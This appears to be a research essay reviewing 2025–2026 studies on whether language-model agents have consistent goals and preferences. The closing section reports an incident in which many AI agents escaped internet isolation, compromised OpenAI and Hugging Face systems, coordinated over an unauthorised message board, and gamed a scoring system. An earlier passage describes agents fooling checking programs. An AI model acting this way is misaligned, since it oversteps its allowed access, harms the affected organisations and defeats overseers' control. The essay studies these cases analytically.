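In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) combined tests of an agent's behaviour with attempts to read its internal states. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose the best move less often on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the location of the goal and not to familiar layouts.

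The experimenters then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always suppress this association. Shard theory predicts roughly this behaviour, although a single agent that wrongly believed the key might be useful would make the same mistakes.

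To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small separate networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred and captured walls poorly, but even in the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. About 87% of the model's moves were the best available on the real map, and about 82% were the best available on the reconstructed one, so the 82% figure is weaker evidence that the model acted on an internal map than it would be alone.

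About 58% of its mistakes would have been correct on the reconstructed map, so some may have come from a poor map rather than a lack of purpose. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a mistake will sometimes look correct on a wrong map by chance.

Another probe tried to predict the model's plans from its activity just before the first move. It predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, which is far above the 0.1% expected by chance but weak evidence of a detailed plan. The experimenters also altered the model's activity as if the agent or the goal had moved, but this changed its choices only when they altered every layer of the network at once. The probes therefore show that the model's activity contains information about the goal, but not that the model uses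 the representations they read to choose its moves.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

At any point in training, a single score adjusts all of a language model's weights. An animal has several needs, and in Dulberg and colleagues' simulation each need trained its own module. A language model's training does not divide it that way, so any conflicting tendencies probably come from the variety of its training data and from later training that conflicted with earlier training. Still, training on a single objective can produce more than one goal. The mouse in the maze was trained only to get the cheese, but it ended up drawn to both the cheese and the corner.

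A language model also has no body to keep alive. Dehaene and Naccache point out that it has no fixed location and receives no signals of pleasure or pain. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives a common scale of value from the body's distance from its set points, and a language model has none. It also lacks the single body that may help keep a split-brain patient's hemispheres acting together. A language model must produce one next word, but that is a much weaker constraint than having one body, because its successive sentences can support opposite conclusions.

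The most important difference may be that many copies of a model run at the same time. They share weights but hold separate conversations, and Dehaene and Naccache note that a conversation leaves the weights unchanged. Within a conversation, the model can look back at everything written so far more reliably than a person can remember it. But a plan does not carry over to the next conversation unless some other system stores it, so the connections over time that Bratman thinks unify a person are mostly missing.

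It is therefore unclear whether the agent would be the network, the character or a single running copy. A company could use one copy to negotiate for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. Each copy might pursue its client's interests consistently throughout the negotiation, although the network they share would have no preference about the price.

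## How consistent language models are when tested

A language model will state a preference about the price of a house when asked, even if the network behind it has none. Researchers can question it far more often than they could question a person, and they can put each question in a fresh conversation so that the model can't adjust an answer to match its earlier ones.

### Forced choices and utility functions

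In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one set of preferences describes a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and counted the answers.

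They then searched for the utilities that best fitted these counts. Each outcome has an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering, and

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a number into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. If x scores 1 on average, y scores 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.5), so the model should choose x 69% of the time.

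With 500 averages and 500 variances, this formula covers all 124,750 pairs of outcomes. If it predicts choices left out of the fit, it captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, these predictions became more accurate and cycles became rarer. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the figure was below 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted score more than 60% of the time.

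Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, but some of their own results complicate this. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Its choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later also fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply over the first months and slowly afterwards. If a sum loses value according to 1 / (1 + 0.1 × months), for example, $1,000 now beats $1,150 in two months, which is worth $958. But $1,150 in fourteen months, worth $479, beats $1,000 in twelve, worth $455. A chooser who applied this curve afresh each month would plan to wait for the larger sum, then change its mind as the smaller one came due. Mazeika and colleagues only offered choices between money now and money later, so they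 did not find out whether GPT-4o would do this.

Stating a preference also has no consequences for a model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models again had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. The models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting a list, than when it was creative. However, several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, and the researchers had to correct for this. They also cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

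### Making an outcome better in steps

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not predict preferences among new ones well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A if A improves. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a town's clinic, for example, might run from one that opens one morning a month to one that never closes. People and another model checked that each ladder went from worse to better, and 100 ladders remained.

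The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over one fixed statement. If the model's preferences are coherent, the curve should never fall as the steps improve. A curve would fail if the model chose the fourth step 50% of the time and the better fifth step 48% of the time. The table shows the share of curves that passed, with and without *reasoning*, in which a model works through a question in writing before it answers.

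| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When the researchers asked these models to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one at least 95% of the time. So a model would choose the better clinic over the worse one, the worse one over some other outcome, and that other outcome over the better clinic. Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, although Mazeika and colleagues would predict that larger models do better. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

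The test is strict, because a single dip fails the whole curve. Random variation probably explains few of the dips, since the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, and they report that most choices were close to all or nothing. But with that setting, a model can also pass by ignoring the steps, because its curve stays flat if it rejects all seven clinics in favour of a cure for malaria. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning, only 58% of them showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

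The models responded to the improvements, though not in perfect order. Knowing an outcome's step helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The order held best for outcomes about life and species, where 89% of curves passed with reasoning, and worst for personal freedom (39%) and religion (43%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from.

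### One ranking or several

If that is right, the inconsistency may have a structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Cycles like this were too large and too frequent for any single ranking with independent random errors to explain. They persisted when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

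Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and picks one at random for each answer, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". The model's choices can then form cycles for the same reason that a majority vote among subagents can. In many cases this explanation predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, their method found one ranking in Gemma 4 31B and the equivalent of nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. It found between two and three in the pooled answers of many people.

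The results for city populations count against identifying each ranking with a subagent, or with one of the characters that a model can simulate. There is only one correct order of cities by size, but OLMo 3 7B's answers also needed nearly five rankings to explain them. Those rankings are more likely to come from different rough guides to a city's size, such as how famous it is, than from different values. Chawla and colleagues say only that the choices look as if they came from several rankings.

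*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It gave five models, including GPT-5.2, 12 sets each of moral dilemmas of varying severity. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but no model was consistent in all 12. There was little evidence that models drew their answers from several rankings. The two studies used different models, questions and statistical tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

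### Whether preferences affect the work

Choosing between "A" and "B" is also a small part of what people use models for. If a model's utilities are goals, they should influence how it does other tasks. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) found that the values small models showed in short answers correlated only weakly with those they showed in longer arguments.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first fitted utilities for outcomes such as saving a number of people from a given country or adopting a given policy. The fitted utilities predicted held-back choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would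 fund a particular outcome, sometimes one it ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Three other models compared work done for the two kinds of outcome without knowing which was which.

| What the researchers varied | How often the first version won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
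| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when asked to make an effort, and the judges could tell. Promising a harmful outcome also affected the quality of the writing, though the researchers chose outcomes that training had probably taught every model to avoid.

The models may not have treated the sponsor's offer as real. People can also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it. But a ranking that affects only a model's answers about the ranking is a poor candidate for a goal. Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave on donations and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed.

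### Prices that don't fit together

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the user had no preference between them.

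Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for a room that costs $150, and up to $260 for a room that costs $180. The first room is then worth $50 more than its price and the second $80 more. If these estimates come from one utility function, the model should also estimate that the second room's price could rise by $30 before the user stopped preferring it. An estimate of $10 would contradict the earlier ones, and an estimate of −$10 would imply that the user already prefers the first room.

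Each model answered every question 15 times, and the researchers compared the averages to reduce the effect of random variation. They tested nine combinations of item type and user description. They could rule out a single utility function in all nine for five models, and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B. The best-fitting utility functions differed from the average answers by 2–6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19–45% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, a model's answers to the two kinds of question reliably favoured opposite offers.

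This resembles the students who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. But the models were estimating a user's preferences, not expressing their own, so mistaken estimates are as good an explanation as conflicting values. Ford and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, and people might have done no better.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Another approach is to look at how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

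error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter.

One of their versions of this calculation represents an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measures squared distances between lists. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A, and a model answers A twice and B eight times. Its average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0) and the correct one is (1, 0, 0, 0). Bias² is the squared distance between them, 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The squared distance from the average answer is 1.28 for each A answer and 0.08 for each B answer, so the variance, which is the mean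 of these, is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32.

| Ten answers to one question | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A twice, B eight times | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| A twice, B and C three times each, D twice | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 46% |
| A eight times, B twice | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 80% |

Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many, so a model that is usually right can still have the highest score.

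Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. For most questions, they collected at least 30 attempts.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence.

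The effect of model size on consistency was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes of every kind. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

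Two methods reduced error-incoherence. Raising the *reasoning budget*, the amount of reasoning that the user allows, lowered it slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the second row of the table, averaging ten answers would cut variance from 0.74 to 0.074 and error-incoherence from 46% to 8%.

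Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason they give is that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective. That argument is weak by itself, because training doesn't pick a system at random.

They also state an important limit. Bias arises when a model departs from its training objective, or when the objective departs from what its designers intended. They think the objectives in their tasks were well specified. Where an objective is badly specified, they worry that the second kind of bias would come to dominate as more capable models reduced all the other errors. For example, an agent rewarded whenever a checking program approves its work might learn to fool the program, and a more capable agent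 would fool it more reliably.

### What scattered errors show about goals

A model can have a goal and still give varied wrong answers on a test. A student who badly wants to pass a chemistry exam may guess B today and D tomorrow because she doesn't know the answer, so her error-incoherence is high even though her goal is clear. A student who gives the same wrong answer every time probably has a false belief rather than a wish to fail. On questions with one correct answer, the measure mainly distinguishes ignorance that leads to varied answers from misconceptions that lead to the same wrong answer each time. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, and its behaviour is good evidence that it wants cheese, although all its errors are scattered.

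Hägele and colleagues could reply that they are predicting what failures will look like, whatever goals lie behind them, and that an agent that acts inconsistently will struggle to carry out a long plan. That is a fair point about plans that one mistake can ruin, but an agent that notices a failure can try something else, and then its actions may vary a great deal while the outcome stays the same. Hägele and colleagues expect such correction to be hard in the real world, where an agent often can't undo what it has done, but in software it can often try again.

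### Agents that worked together for days

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests kept trying and got past controls that isolated them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

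OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents that coordinated an attack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate computing environment. He says that within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

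This looks much more like a goal than anything in the forced-choice tests. The agents kept working towards one outcome as obstacles changed, and shared what they learned. Many separate habits, each triggered by its own cue, would be unlikely to produce this behavior. The message board may also have supplied what a single conversation lacks. It preserved a plan after any one agent stopped working on it, as Bratman thinks intentions do for a person, and it let agents correct one another's mistakes, much as averaging reduces errors.

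However, the incident does not refute Hägele and colleagues. If the agents were after a high score by any means the scoring system would accept, their behaviour fits the caveat about badly specified objectives. It is also a single case, which drew attention because the agents got so far. Groups of agents whose efforts scattered and came to nothing would not have prompted an investigation, so the case is little evidence of how often agents behave this way. It also shows persistence towards only one outcome in one setting, and the same model might still contradict itself about clinics or hotel rooms.

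Researchers could measure how consistent such conduct is by running a similar test many times in a closed environment and recording the route the agents took and the result they reached. If the routes varied but most runs ended in the same kind of cheating, the agents would be pursuing a goal by different means. If the results varied as much as the routes, the July incident would look more like one lucky run among many muddled ones.
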